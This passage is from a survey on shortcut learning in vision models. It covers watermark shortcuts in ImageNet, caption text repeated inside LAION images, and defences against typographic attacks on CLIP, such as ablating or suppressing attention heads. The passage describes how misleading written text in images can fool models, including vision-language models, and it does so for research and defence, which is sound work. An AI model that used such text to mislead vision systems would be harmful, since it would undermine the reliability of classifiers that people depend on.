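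Lapuschkin and colleagues give two likely reasons why the deep network, unlike the Fisher vector classifier, ignored the tag. The network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, and the Fisher vector method measures each area of the picture separately, which makes a mark in a fixed corner easy to use. But depth alone doesn't stop a network from using the tags. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), the heatmaps of a deep network trained to tell PASCAL's horse pictures from ImageNet pictures also highlighted them.

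### Chinese characters on cartons

ImageNet is too large for anyone to inspect heatmaps one by one. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) used a program to group the heatmaps of a standard network, VGG-16, within each class. They ranked the classes by how clearly the groups separated, then looked at the suspicious groups. In the class "carton", they found pictures with a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle and another in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin watermark also appeared in other classes.

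The ranking was only a guide, since "laptop" ranked near the top because it contained many near-copies of one picture, and some classes near the bottom still had suspicious features. To check a candidate, Anders and colleagues cut the watermark out of an affected picture and pasted it onto every picture in the validation set. A network that uses the characters to identify cartons should then misclassify other objects as cartons.

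Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, turned this test into a benchmark called ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to ImageNet's test pictures. The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop in accuracy across the models they tested was 10.6%, according to Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*. Li and colleagues describe the watermark as a shortcut that affects nearly every modern vision model. They also found that training methods meant to reduce reliance on one shortcut tended to increase reliance on others.

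Lettering across a picture also hides part of the object, so a loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the network treats the characters as evidence for "carton". Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, ran a narrower test on VGG-16, using only carton and the four classes that the network most often confused with it (crate, envelope, packet and safe). Adding Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the pictures that didn't show cartons lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. If the five classes are equally large, the altered pictures make up a fifth of the test, so roughly 30% of them went from right to wrong.

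Chormai and colleagues then identified the part of the "carton" score that came from the watermark and subtracted it. This recovered 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, which is good evidence that the characters lowered accuracy by raising the "carton" score. Mistakes would probably be less frequent for objects that look less like cartons.

Bykov and colleagues compared different kinds of writing. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made four altered copies of each, with seven random characters in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script, or seven random digits. They then recorded the scores that 20 trained networks gave to each of the 1,000 classes. For class $k$, they calculated

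$$\text{AUC}_k=P\left(h_k(x')>h_k(x)\right)$$

This is the chance that a random picture with a watermark, $x'$, scores higher for the class than a random picture without one, $x$. A value of 0.5 means the watermark makes no difference by this measure, and 1 means every watermarked picture outscores every unwatermarked one.

Chinese characters had much larger effects than the other three kinds of writing, so the results can't be due only to lettering that covers the object. The affected classes included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has an obvious connection with Chinese writing. The classes most affected by the other watermarks, such as "web site" and "book jacket", usually contain text. Because the Chinese characters were random, the networks must have responded to the look of the script and not to a particular word.

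In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to the Chinese characters. A watermark can raise a class's score without making it the highest, so this sensitivity doesn't necessarily cause wrong answers. It can still matter when programmers reuse a network's features for a new task. Bykov and colleagues kept DenseNet-161's features and trained a new final layer on another collection of objects. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most to the characters made the new classes much less sensitive to them. Leaving out up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy.

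### Why ordinary test sets miss the fault

Suppose that a share $q$ of horse pictures have a tag, in the test set as in the training set. If a classifier recognises every tagged horse and a share $a$ of the others, its accuracy on horse pictures is

$$q+(1-q)a$$

With $q=0.2$ and $a=0.75$, this is 80%. Another classifier that ignores the tag and recognises 80% of all horses gets the same score. The first classifier would do worse on horses without tags and, more seriously, would call a tagged car a horse. The test set won't reveal the second fault unless it contains cars with the horse tag.

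Anders and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They coloured 20% of the training pictures of one digit and left all the others white, repeating this for each digit in turn. The networks were about 99% accurate on test pictures with the same pattern of colouring, where the colour improved accuracy by only about 0.02%. When every test picture was coloured, some networks' accuracy fell to as little as 10%, because they almost always named the digit that had been coloured in training. A cue can therefore determine most of a network's answers even if the network hardly needed it during training.

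*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes a test for such faults that uses chest X-rays. The researchers assigned a symbol to each of five labels and added symbols to 90% of the training pictures. The symbols were correct on nine in ten of those, so 81% of all training pictures had the right symbols, 9% had the wrong ones and 10% had none. For each label, one test set had the symbol on the pictures to which the label applied, and a second had it on the pictures to which the label didn't apply. A model that relies on the symbols should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second, but relying on them would mostly help it on a test set that resembles the training data.

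Anders and colleagues point out that a network that stops using a watermark should lose some accuracy on an ordinary test, because the watermark helps to predict the label there. They retrained VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes after adding the carton watermark to pictures of all kinds. The network did about as well as before on ordinary pictures and clearly better when every picture had the watermark. Both tests are necessary because the ordinary one alone would have shown no benefit.

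### Captions that repeat the writing

A watermark connects one pattern to one or a few classes. Captions can create a more general connection because they often repeat the words in the picture. A model that learns to match words in pictures to the same words in captions can do so for any word, including "iPod" on a note beside an apple.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images and captions from the web. They ran text-recognition software on every image and compared the words it found with the caption. If $C$ is the set of words in the caption and $T$ the set of words in the image, the share of the caption that the image repeats is

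$$\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C|}$$

One image in the collection shows a mug with the caption "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". The first four of the caption's seven words (57%) are printed on the mug, and only the last three describe the object.

Of the 1.99 billion images, 54.6% contained text. In 61% of these, at least one word also appeared in the caption. Over the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words appeared in the image, or 30.5% if near-matches count. Counting near-matches allows for errors by the text-recognition software but can also pair different words. Matches also include words such as "the" and "by", so not every match names something in the picture.

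Filtering may have increased the overlap. LAION's makers scored the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP and discarded those with a similarity below 0.28. CLIP can read text in images, so an image whose text repeats its caption was more likely to pass. Lin and colleagues compared LAION with CC12M, a smaller web collection whose makers filtered it with rules instead of CLIP. In CC12M, 37.1% of the images contained text and 6.2% of caption words appeared in the image. Both figures are lower than LAION's, which fits this explanation, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

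To measure how much the text contributes to CLIP's scores, Lin and colleagues erased it and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas of the same image in the shape of another image's text:

| Image shown to CLIP | Mean similarity to the caption |
|---|---|
| Original, with text | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.326 |
| Only words from the caption erased | 0.299 |
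| Random areas erased instead | 0.334 |

Erasing all the text lowered the similarity score between image and caption by 0.029 more than erasing random areas did. CLIP multiplies its similarities by about 100, so this difference divides the caption's odds against any one rival caption by about 17, if the rival's score stays the same. Erasing only the words that also appeared in the caption had almost as much effect as erasing all the text.

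Erasing a random area is an imperfect control because text is often on the object itself, as on the mug, so erasing the text may remove more of the object. The pairs had also already passed CLIP's filter, so text probably matters more to their scores than to those of unfiltered pairs. Not every score depended on text, and some rose when it was erased. For instance, a name on a bag can make the image match a caption about the bag less well.

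Lin and colleagues also gave two models pictures of single words on a blank background and measured the similarity between each picture and the same word as text. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, a version trained on LAION-2B. The researchers conclude that OpenCLIP is more biased towards text. But similarities from separately trained models may not be on the same scale, and the results from the sticky-note photographs suggest the opposite, since a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B gave the wrong word as its answer less often than OpenAI's. A model can match pictures of words closely to their text and still give enough weight to the object beside a word to identify it.

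### Training with and without text

These comparisons show that captions repeat text and that CLIP responds to it, but not that one caused the other. For that, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different selections from LAION, keeping the number of pairs and the other settings the same. This table shows how accurately the models classified ImageNet photographs after training on 12 million pairs:

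| Training images | ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Random selection | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| All with text | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| All with text, no caption words repeated | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| All with text, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| All with text, every caption word repeated | 2.1% | 1.7% |

The accuracy in the third row may be low because the models learned to match words instead of objects, or because the images were poor examples. Many pictures with text are posters, book covers or slides, and a model can't learn much about dogs from a collection with few dogs in it.

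The fourth row helps to separate these explanations because all of its images contain text, but the software found none of the words in their captions. Models trained on these images did almost as well as those trained on a random selection. Text in an image therefore doesn't by itself make the pair useless for learning about objects, and Lin and colleagues conclude that captions repeated in the image matter more than the presence of text.

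The images in the fourth row probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect. Lin and colleagues found that captions are more likely to repeat large words than small ones, so choosing pairs whose captions don't repeat the text favours images with small lettering, such as a distant shop sign, over posters. Captions with a higher share of repeated words were also shorter. A stricter experiment would use the same images twice, once with captions that repeat the text and once with captions that describe only the objects.

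The advantage of text-free images also doesn't prove that pairs with text do harm. About 45% of LAION's images have no text, so a random selection of 12 million pairs contains only about 5.5 million text-free images, less than half as many as the text-free selection. The additional text-free images could account for ViT-B's extra 5.6 points even if pairs with text were just less useful.

A smaller experiment supports the idea that text in training images does more harm when the captions repeat it. ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs from LAION reached 22.8% on ImageNet when the training images had no text and 7.1% when they contained text. With 3 million pairs from CC12M, whose captions repeat the text in images less, the figures were 20.6% and 16.1%.

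Training data also affected how well the CC12M models learned to match written words. ResNet-50's average similarity on the single-word test was 0.121 after training on images without text, 0.186 after training on a random selection and 0.220 after training on images with text. These models had the same architecture and training method, so the comparison is safer than the one between CLIP and OpenCLIP. However, more repetition didn't always improve word matching, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the shorter captions may be responsible.

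CLIP's own score can be a poor guide to good training data. In another selection, Lin and colleagues chose 3 million image-caption pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 when they erased the text in the images. Before erasing, these pairs had an average score of 0.376, compared with 0.319 for pairs whose score rose without the text. But a ViT-B trained on the higher-scoring pairs reached only 0.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 12.3% for one trained on the others. These are extreme selections, and a high score can also mean that a caption describes the object well, but filtering by the score is risky without checking what produced it.

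### Filtering out text and its costs

The simplest remedy is to remove every image that contains text. Lin and colleagues did this to LAION-2B, then kept only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a sufficient score for visual quality, and removed duplicates. This left 107 million pairs, on which they trained a new model:

| | Filtered LAION | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 107 million | 400 million | 2 billion |
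| Similarity to single written words | 0.163 | 0.317 | 0.368 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 52.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| Average over 38 tasks | 44.3% | 52.5% | 56.5% |

The new model responded much less to written words but was 10.7 points less accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP. The drop in accuracy can't be attributed to removing text alone, because the new model also had about a quarter as many training pairs. About 900 million LAION images contain no text, so the other filters removed more than seven times as many pairs as they kept. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from another collection reached only 45.9%, so a small, carefully chosen set can produce a more accurate model than a much larger one. The new model has not been shown to resist typographic attacks, because the word test used blank backgrounds and no competing object.

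Removing text more clearly harms performance on tasks that require reading. Lin and colleagues measured this with BLIP, a vision-language model that can also answer questions and write captions. They trained BLIP on 3 million pairs from each selection, then trained it further for each task. The questions in TextVQA are about writing in a picture, while those in VQAv2 are mostly about other things. In the retrieval tests, the model had to find the picture that matched a caption on its first attempt. These tests used TextCaps, which has captions that require reading, and COCO, which has captions of everyday scenes.

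| Training images | TextVQA | VQAv2 | TextCaps retrieval | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 13.7% | 71.2% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| Random selection | 15.4% | 71.1% | 56.3% | 48.9% |
| All with text | 19.1% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 42.9% |

Training on text-free images cut TextCaps retrieval from 56.3% to 31.8% and improved COCO retrieval by only about one point, so it would be a poor choice for a developer who wants a model to read shop signs. Training only on pairs whose CLIP score depended most on text, falling by at least 0.3 when the text was erased, gave 60.1% on TextCaps retrieval and 26.6% on COCO retrieval. Both results were worse than with an ordinary selection of images with text.

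A more selective filter keeps an image with text if the rest of the picture also matches the caption. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) covered the text in each image, calculated the CLIP score of what remained, and dropped pairs whose match had depended mainly on the text. This filter could keep the sheep trainer's mug, because a plain glass mug still fits part of the caption, but it would drop a slide that contains only its title. On ImageNet, a model trained on the remaining pairs did 2% better than one trained only on images without text.

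Maini and colleagues use the filter only to choose which pairs to keep. They then train on the original images, with their text, so a model can still learn to connect the words on the mug with those in the caption. They considered training on the covered versions instead, but this would also hide logos such as Superman's, which is partly a letter and partly a distinctive shape.

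## How CLIP processes written words internally

When CLIP labels an apple an iPod because of a note beside it, the image vector can still contain information about the apple, as Cheng and colleagues' test with longer options indicated. The test did not show how far the object and the word can be separated, or how the word gets into the vector. Researchers have studied these questions by examining the image vector and the parts of the encoder that produce it.

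### Separating words from objects in the image vector

Materzyńska and colleagues first measured how closely CLIP's image encoder links a picture of a written word, such as "playground", to a photograph of the thing it names. They replaced the usual text labels with pictures of the class names in plain lettering, so the image encoder processed both the photographs and the labels. CLIP then matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs to the right name out of 1,000. Guessing would get 0.1% right, so the encoder does link written words to the things they name, but the link is weak, since CLIP reached 56.7% with the same names as text.

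CLIP can also read strings that have no meaning. Given an image of a string and 20,000 candidates as text, it found the match for 76.4% of real words and 61.8% of random strings, most of which were probably not in its training data.

The group then looked for one part of the vector that describes objects without words and another that describes words without objects. They left CLIP unchanged and learned a matrix $W$ that projects its vectors from 512 dimensions onto fewer. Each training example combined an ImageNet photograph, its class name, a random string as text, a picture of that string, and the photograph with the string printed on it. For the projection they called "forget to spell", the loss was

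$$L_\text{forget}=\sum_{\text{object pairs}}L_p-\sum_{\text{word pairs}}L_p+\gamma\,\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

Each $L_p$ is a contrastive loss like CLIP's own, and is low when the two members of a pair have similar vectors after projection. Training pulls together object pairs, such as the photograph with the string and the same photograph without it, and pushes apart word pairs, such as the photograph with the string and the string as text. The last term keeps the projection's directions at right angles and equal in length, so the projection selects part of CLIP's space without distorting it. Without this term, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. A second projection, "learn to spell", used the same pairs with the signs reversed.

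| Task | CLIP, 512 dimensions | Forget to spell, 256 | Learn to spell, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photograph | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Naming it with a string printed on top | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Matching pictures of real words to text | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Matching pictures of nonsense to text | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |

CLIP's ability to read fits into 64 dimensions. The "forget to spell" projection removes almost all of this ability, yet CLIP can still name most of the objects it named before. The test most similar to the apple and the note used 180 photographs of 20 objects with words attached. CLIP named the object in 49.4% of them. This rose to 77.2% with the projection, even though the projection was trained only with text added by computer. So for many of the pictures that CLIP got wrong, the image vector still contained enough information to identify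 the object.

The separation isn't complete. The projection lost six points on ordinary photographs, so it discarded some information about objects along with the words. Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to steer an image generator towards a text prompt. With the "learn to spell" projection, the generator produced rough but legible letters. With the "forget to spell" projection, it mostly produced pictures without words, though nonsense prompts still gave textures that resembled writing.

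### Where the word reaches the class token

The projections work on the finished vector, so they can't show how information about the word got there. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced that process through five CLIP models whose vision transformers range in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

These models process a picture's patches together with one extra item, the class token, whose final state becomes the image vector. Each layer has several attention heads. To update the class token, each head gives the patches and the class token itself weights that add up to 1, takes the weighted average of their contents and adds the result to the class token. All the information about the picture in the image vector comes through these heads.

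Hufe and colleagues printed a wrong class name at a random position on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. The object probe improved gradually through the layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in all five models. Both probes usually improved after a layer's attention heads and got worse after its MLP, which processes each token separately. The group therefore searched the attention heads for the source of the information about the word.

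The abrupt rise shows where the word becomes easy to read from the class token. The encoder may have recognised the letters earlier in the patches, which the probes did not examine. Probes also cannot show whether CLIP uses the information, so the next steps involve changing the model.

To find candidate heads, the group measured how much of each head's attention went to text. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had little writing of their own, so they knew which patches contained it. If $A_t(x)$ is the weight that head $i$ in layer $\ell$ gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$, the typographic attention score is

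$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

The sums over $t$ exclude the class token's attention to itself. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to the text patches and 0.1 to the other patches, that image adds 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, to the head's score. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. They were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contained them.

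A high score doesn't prove that a head transmits words. The head might attend to the letters but pass on something else, or it might attend mostly to the bottom edge of any picture.

### Ablating the heads

Hufe and colleagues tested the candidates by ablation, starting with the highest score. Ablating a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero, while its contributions to the patches stay as they were. If $C$ is the set of heads ablated so far and $H$ the next candidate, they calculated

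$$\text{gain}=\text{Acc}_\text{word}(C\cup H)-\text{Acc}_\text{word}(C)$$

$$\text{cost}=\text{Acc}_\text{clean}(\varnothing)-\text{Acc}_\text{clean}(C\cup H)$$

$\text{Acc}_\text{word}$ is accuracy at naming objects in pictures with added words, and $\text{Acc}_\text{clean}$ is accuracy on the original pictures. The search kept a head if it raised $\text{Acc}_\text{word}$ and the total drop in $\text{Acc}_\text{clean}$ stayed below one percentage point. It skipped heads that did not raise $\text{Acc}_\text{word}$, and stopped when a head would have pushed the drop past the limit or after ten skips in a row.

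The table shows accuracy before and after ablation. It also includes a simple alternative, in which a text detector finds the writing and a program blurs it before CLIP processes the picture.

| Model | Heads ablated | Objects with added words | Same pictures, text blurred instead | Objects, clean pictures | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
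| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The largest gain was 22.06 points, for ViT-G. No model lost a full point on clean pictures, and the ablation removed at most 10.1% of a model's heads, in ViT-L. CLIP names more objects correctly without these heads, so they help cause the mistakes.

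The group had selected the heads for their effect on ImageNet-100 pictures with added words, so success on more such pictures could partly reflect the selection. Other collections provide a better test. Ablating the same heads raised accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' 180 photographs by 9.4 to 31.1 points, depending on the model, and on photographs of food with added words by 20 to 29 points. The one-point limit on lost accuracy for clean pictures did not always hold, as ViT-L lost 1.7 points on clean pictures of aircraft and 1.2 on clean pictures of food.

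Ablating these heads makes a model less easily misled by the note on the apple, but also worse at reading a street sign or the label on a tin. The last column of the table shows this loss on a test in which the model had to match a cropped picture of a word to the right entry in a short list. ViT-B lost more than half of its accuracy, and even ViT-H lost 12 points. Hufe and colleagues recommend ablated models only where misleading text is a bigger danger than poor reading. Their example is a CLIP model for skin lesions, which identified melanomas with 84.1% accuracy on one set of pictures and 62.1% when the pictures contained misleading text. Ablating heads selected on a different set of lesions raised the second figure to 81.4%.

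Blurring the text worked better than ablation in all five models, with the largest difference, almost 11 points, in ViT-G. Some information about the word probably still reaches the class token after ablation, for instance through heads that the search did not select. The difference can't be due to letters covering part of the object, because a blurred box covers at least as much.

### Adjusting attention by degrees

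Ablation switches a head off completely, but Hufe and colleagues also varied the strength of the selected heads by adjusting the class token's attention to itself. In ViT-B's highest-scoring head, the total attention to patches was usually higher when a picture had an added word. Pictures without an added word fell into two groups, and those in the group with higher attention contained incidental text such as watermarks. When a picture contains no text, the head seems to leave more of its weight on the class token, where it has little effect. This is known as an attention sink.

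The total attention to patches distinguished pictures with added words from the originals with an AUC of 0.887. A linear classifier trained for the same task scored 1.0, but it also classified many originals with real writing as free of text, because it had learned to recognise the added lettering rather than writing in general. A probe's high accuracy can be misleading in the same way if all of its training pictures were made using the same method.

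For the intervention, the group set the class token's attention to itself to a fixed value $\alpha$ in each selected head and rescaled the attention to the patches, $A^*$, to fill the remainder:

$$A^{\alpha}=\left[\alpha,\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_t A^*_t}\,A^*\right]$$

If a head's attention weights are 0.6 for the class token and 0.1 and 0.3 for two patches, setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 reduces the patch weights to 0.05 and 0.15. Setting it to 0.2 raises them to 0.2 and 0.6. At $\alpha=1$, nothing from the patches passes through the head to the class token.

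The word's effect weakened as attention to the class token increased. One figure caption in *Dyslexify* gives the opposite direction, but it contradicts the paper's formula and description of the results. A later test on five models, described below, also found that the word had the least effect at $\alpha=1$. This dose-response pattern is stronger evidence than ablation alone, because ablating a head might change the answer just by disturbing the network.

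### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues' search needs labelled pictures because it measures accuracy after each head. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced this search with a calculation on unlabelled photographs. They added text to the photographs in known places, then considered both where a head attends and what it passes on.

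Let $v_t$ be the content that a head takes from patch $t$, and let $u$ be a direction in the head's output space, standing for one possible concept. The head's output along that direction is $F=\sum_t A_t\,(v_t\cdot u)$. If $s_t$ is the raw attention score for patch $t$, before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t}=A_t\,(v_t\cdot u-F)$$

The value for a patch is large if the patch receives much attention and carries more of the concept than the head's weighted average. A head scores highly if the positive values are concentrated on the patches with text. The researchers averaged the score over many random directions instead of training anything to find meaningful ones. They argue that this works because each head has a fairly small output space, so some random directions will come close to a concept the head represents. The calculation used 1,280 pictures and took less than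 a minute per model. They then set $\alpha$ to 1 in the heads that stood out within their layer.

The group's other method involves training but no class labels. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), they trained a dictionary of features for each head, so that a few active features at a time could describe its output. They used the dictionaries to calculate a similar text score and a clarity score, which measures how much the pictures that most activate a feature resemble one another. A feature for lettering has low clarity because it responds to book covers, product labels and watermarks that otherwise have little in common, whereas a feature for cats responds to similar pictures. Low clarity therefore suggests that a head handles writing, and the researchers can measure it without adding text to the pictures.

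The next table gives accuracy averaged over five models. RTA-100 is an existing collection of 1,000 pictures with misleading words. For the last column, the group had an image editor add words to photographs as neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and so on.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Words in varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify, repeated in the two studies | 81.3% | 66.1% and 67.0% | 71.4% and 72.8% |
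| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Dictionaries, text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Dictionaries, clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

Both new methods beat Dyslexify, but Dyslexify was rerun for the comparison with less data than Hufe and colleagues had used. Their original results average 68.5% on RTA-100, which reduces the lead of the random directions to about three points. The new methods also searched only the last fifth of the layers, while the head with the highest typographic attention score in ViT-B is near the middle of the network. The methods therefore probably suppress partly different heads, and CLIP may not have a single set of reading heads.

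Suppressing randomly chosen heads can also improve accuracy on pictures with words. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set selected by clarity. On average, the random sets changed accuracy on these pictures by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, but the best draws gained 12 to 17. The clarity selection gained 13 to 23 points and beat every random draw, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. Random sets also lowered clean accuracy by much more than the clarity selection did, by 4 to 12 points on average. A gain on pictures with words is therefore weak evidence about particular heads unless the experimenter compares it with the gains from random sets of the same size.

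The selected heads seem to respond more to the appearance of writing than to words. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the text score ranked the heads in almost the same order in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and in a similar order in ViT-H (0.79). Replacing the text with plain rectangles and textures gave a much less useful ranking in ViT-H. In ViT-B, the smaller model, a blank border worked nearly as well as text, so some of its supposed reading heads may respond to anything along the edge of a picture.

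Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large for a picture without text. With the clarity selection, this reduced the average loss of accuracy on clean pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points, while accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%. They did not measure reading, but the model probably still loses some of its ability to read, since a genuine street sign should trigger the suppression just as a misleading note does.

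These methods have much less effect on models that answer in words. Liu and colleagues applied the random-direction method to the image encoders of seven such models, then asked them questions about pictures with misleading text. Accuracy rose by about 1 to 1.7 points for the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and hardly at all for InternVL3.5. In a later test on Gemma 3, removing random heads worked about as well as removing the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. Hufe and colleagues had expected difficulties with such models, because protecting the class token leaves the word in the patches that the language model receives.

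### Writing in unaltered photographs

All these experiments add words to pictures. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for the influence of writing already present in ImageNet photographs. It trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the final state of the class token as a sum of at most 64 components out of 30,000. Some components responded to watermarks, captions or the characters "O" and "0".

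To estimate how much component $j$ contributes to an answer, they multiplied its activation $a_j$ by the rate at which the similarity $y$ between picture and label changes with it:

$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

$R_j$ approximates how far the similarity would fall if the component were switched off. The group checked these estimates by switching components off in order of $R_j$, which lowered the similarity much faster than switching them off in order of activation. In the two largest models, some of the most active components contributed either nothing or negatively to the right answer.

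They then searched for pictures that scored highly for the wrong class, and flagged any component that contributed far more to that score than it did to the scores of pictures that belonged to the class. After checking by hand, they were left with 232 failures in one CLIP model, 21 of which involved writing in the picture. Most of the others came from class names with two meanings or two parts. These counts depend on the thresholds and the manual check, so they don't measure how often CLIP makes such mistakes. But the 21 cases show that writing misleads CLIP in some unaltered photographs.

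Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors. These classifiers were better at telling real members of a class from pictures with misleading writing than CLIP's usual method, which compares the image with a class name. Both methods used the same image vectors, so the vectors contained the information needed to tell the pictures apart, but the comparison with the class name did not use it well. Adding a template such as "an image of" before the name reduced the problem. However, the linear classifiers relied more than CLIP's text labels did on other accidental features of the training pictures.

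## Backgrounds and accompanying objects

A background can be good evidence about the object in front of it, unlike a note reading "iPod" beside a piece of fruit. Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, for example, so a model that uses the background is not always at fault. An experimenter has to work out when using the background is a fault, and whether the background caused a particular mistake.

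### When context is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a background deserves. Suppose that a picture shows either a cow or a camel. Write $o$ for the animal's appearance and $b$ for the ground, and assume that within each class the two are independent. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{camel}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{cow}\mid o,b)}=\frac{P(\text{camel})}{P(\text{cow})}\cdot\frac{P(o\mid\text{camel})}{P(o\mid\text{cow})}\cdot\frac{P(b\mid\text{camel})}{P(b\mid\text{cow})}$$

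In the earlier example, 95% of the cows stood on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. If the collection has equal numbers of both animals, grass divides the odds of "camel" by 0.95/0.05, or 19. When the animal is close and sharp, its appearance might favour "camel" by 1,000 to 1, and the odds on grass are still 53 to 1 for "camel". When the animal is a distant blur that favours "camel" by only 5 to 1, grass changes the odds to 3.8 to 1 for "cow", so "cow" is the right answer for 79% of such pictures.

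Using the background becomes an error when the frequencies change. At a zoo that keeps both animals on grass, the last factor is 1 and the blur is probably a camel, but a model that learned from the old collection still labels it a cow. Giving the background too much weight is also an error. A model that divides the odds by $19^3$ instead of 19 will label even the sharp camel a cow. Tests with clearly visible objects expose this fault well, because no reasonable weight for the grass would outweigh such strong evidence from the animal.

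### Unfamiliar places and pasted backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that recognition systems found cows in alpine pastures but missed or misnamed them on beaches. For a larger test, they used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals trigger by walking past. Classifiers did very well on new pictures from the locations in their training data but poorly on pictures from other locations. The background hardly changes at one location, so a classifier can easily learn to depend on it. But a new location also changes the light, the camera angle and the distance to the animals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

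*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of backgrounds by editing ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and wheeled vehicles. Some edited pictures showed only the object, some showed only the background, and others placed the object on another picture's background. Networks classified the background-only pictures well above the 11% expected from guessing. In the worst case, when the experimenters chose the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the pictures even though they could classify the objects correctly. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

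The swapped pictures came in two versions, one with a background from the same class and one with a background from a random class. Cutting and pasting may lower accuracy in both, so comparing the two versions measures the background's effect better than comparing either with the original photographs.

Waterbirds, another collection of pasted pictures, shows both waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water and land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of the landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report a much worse result for CLIP on the same collection: 31.5% accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background.

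The versions of CLIP or the class descriptions may have differed. The class names "waterbird" and "landbird" are also a problem, because CLIP could match the words "water" and "land" to the background. Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Its accuracy on the worst combination of breed and setting was between 79.6% and 92.4%, depending on the test. They attribute this partly to the many dogs in CLIP's training data, but the breed names also don't contain words for a setting.

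### CounterAnimal

For *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website for nature observations, instead of pasting images together. They discarded pictures that were mislabelled or of poor quality, and those that showed several kinds of object or no prominent animal. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand as water, grass, snow, sky and so on.

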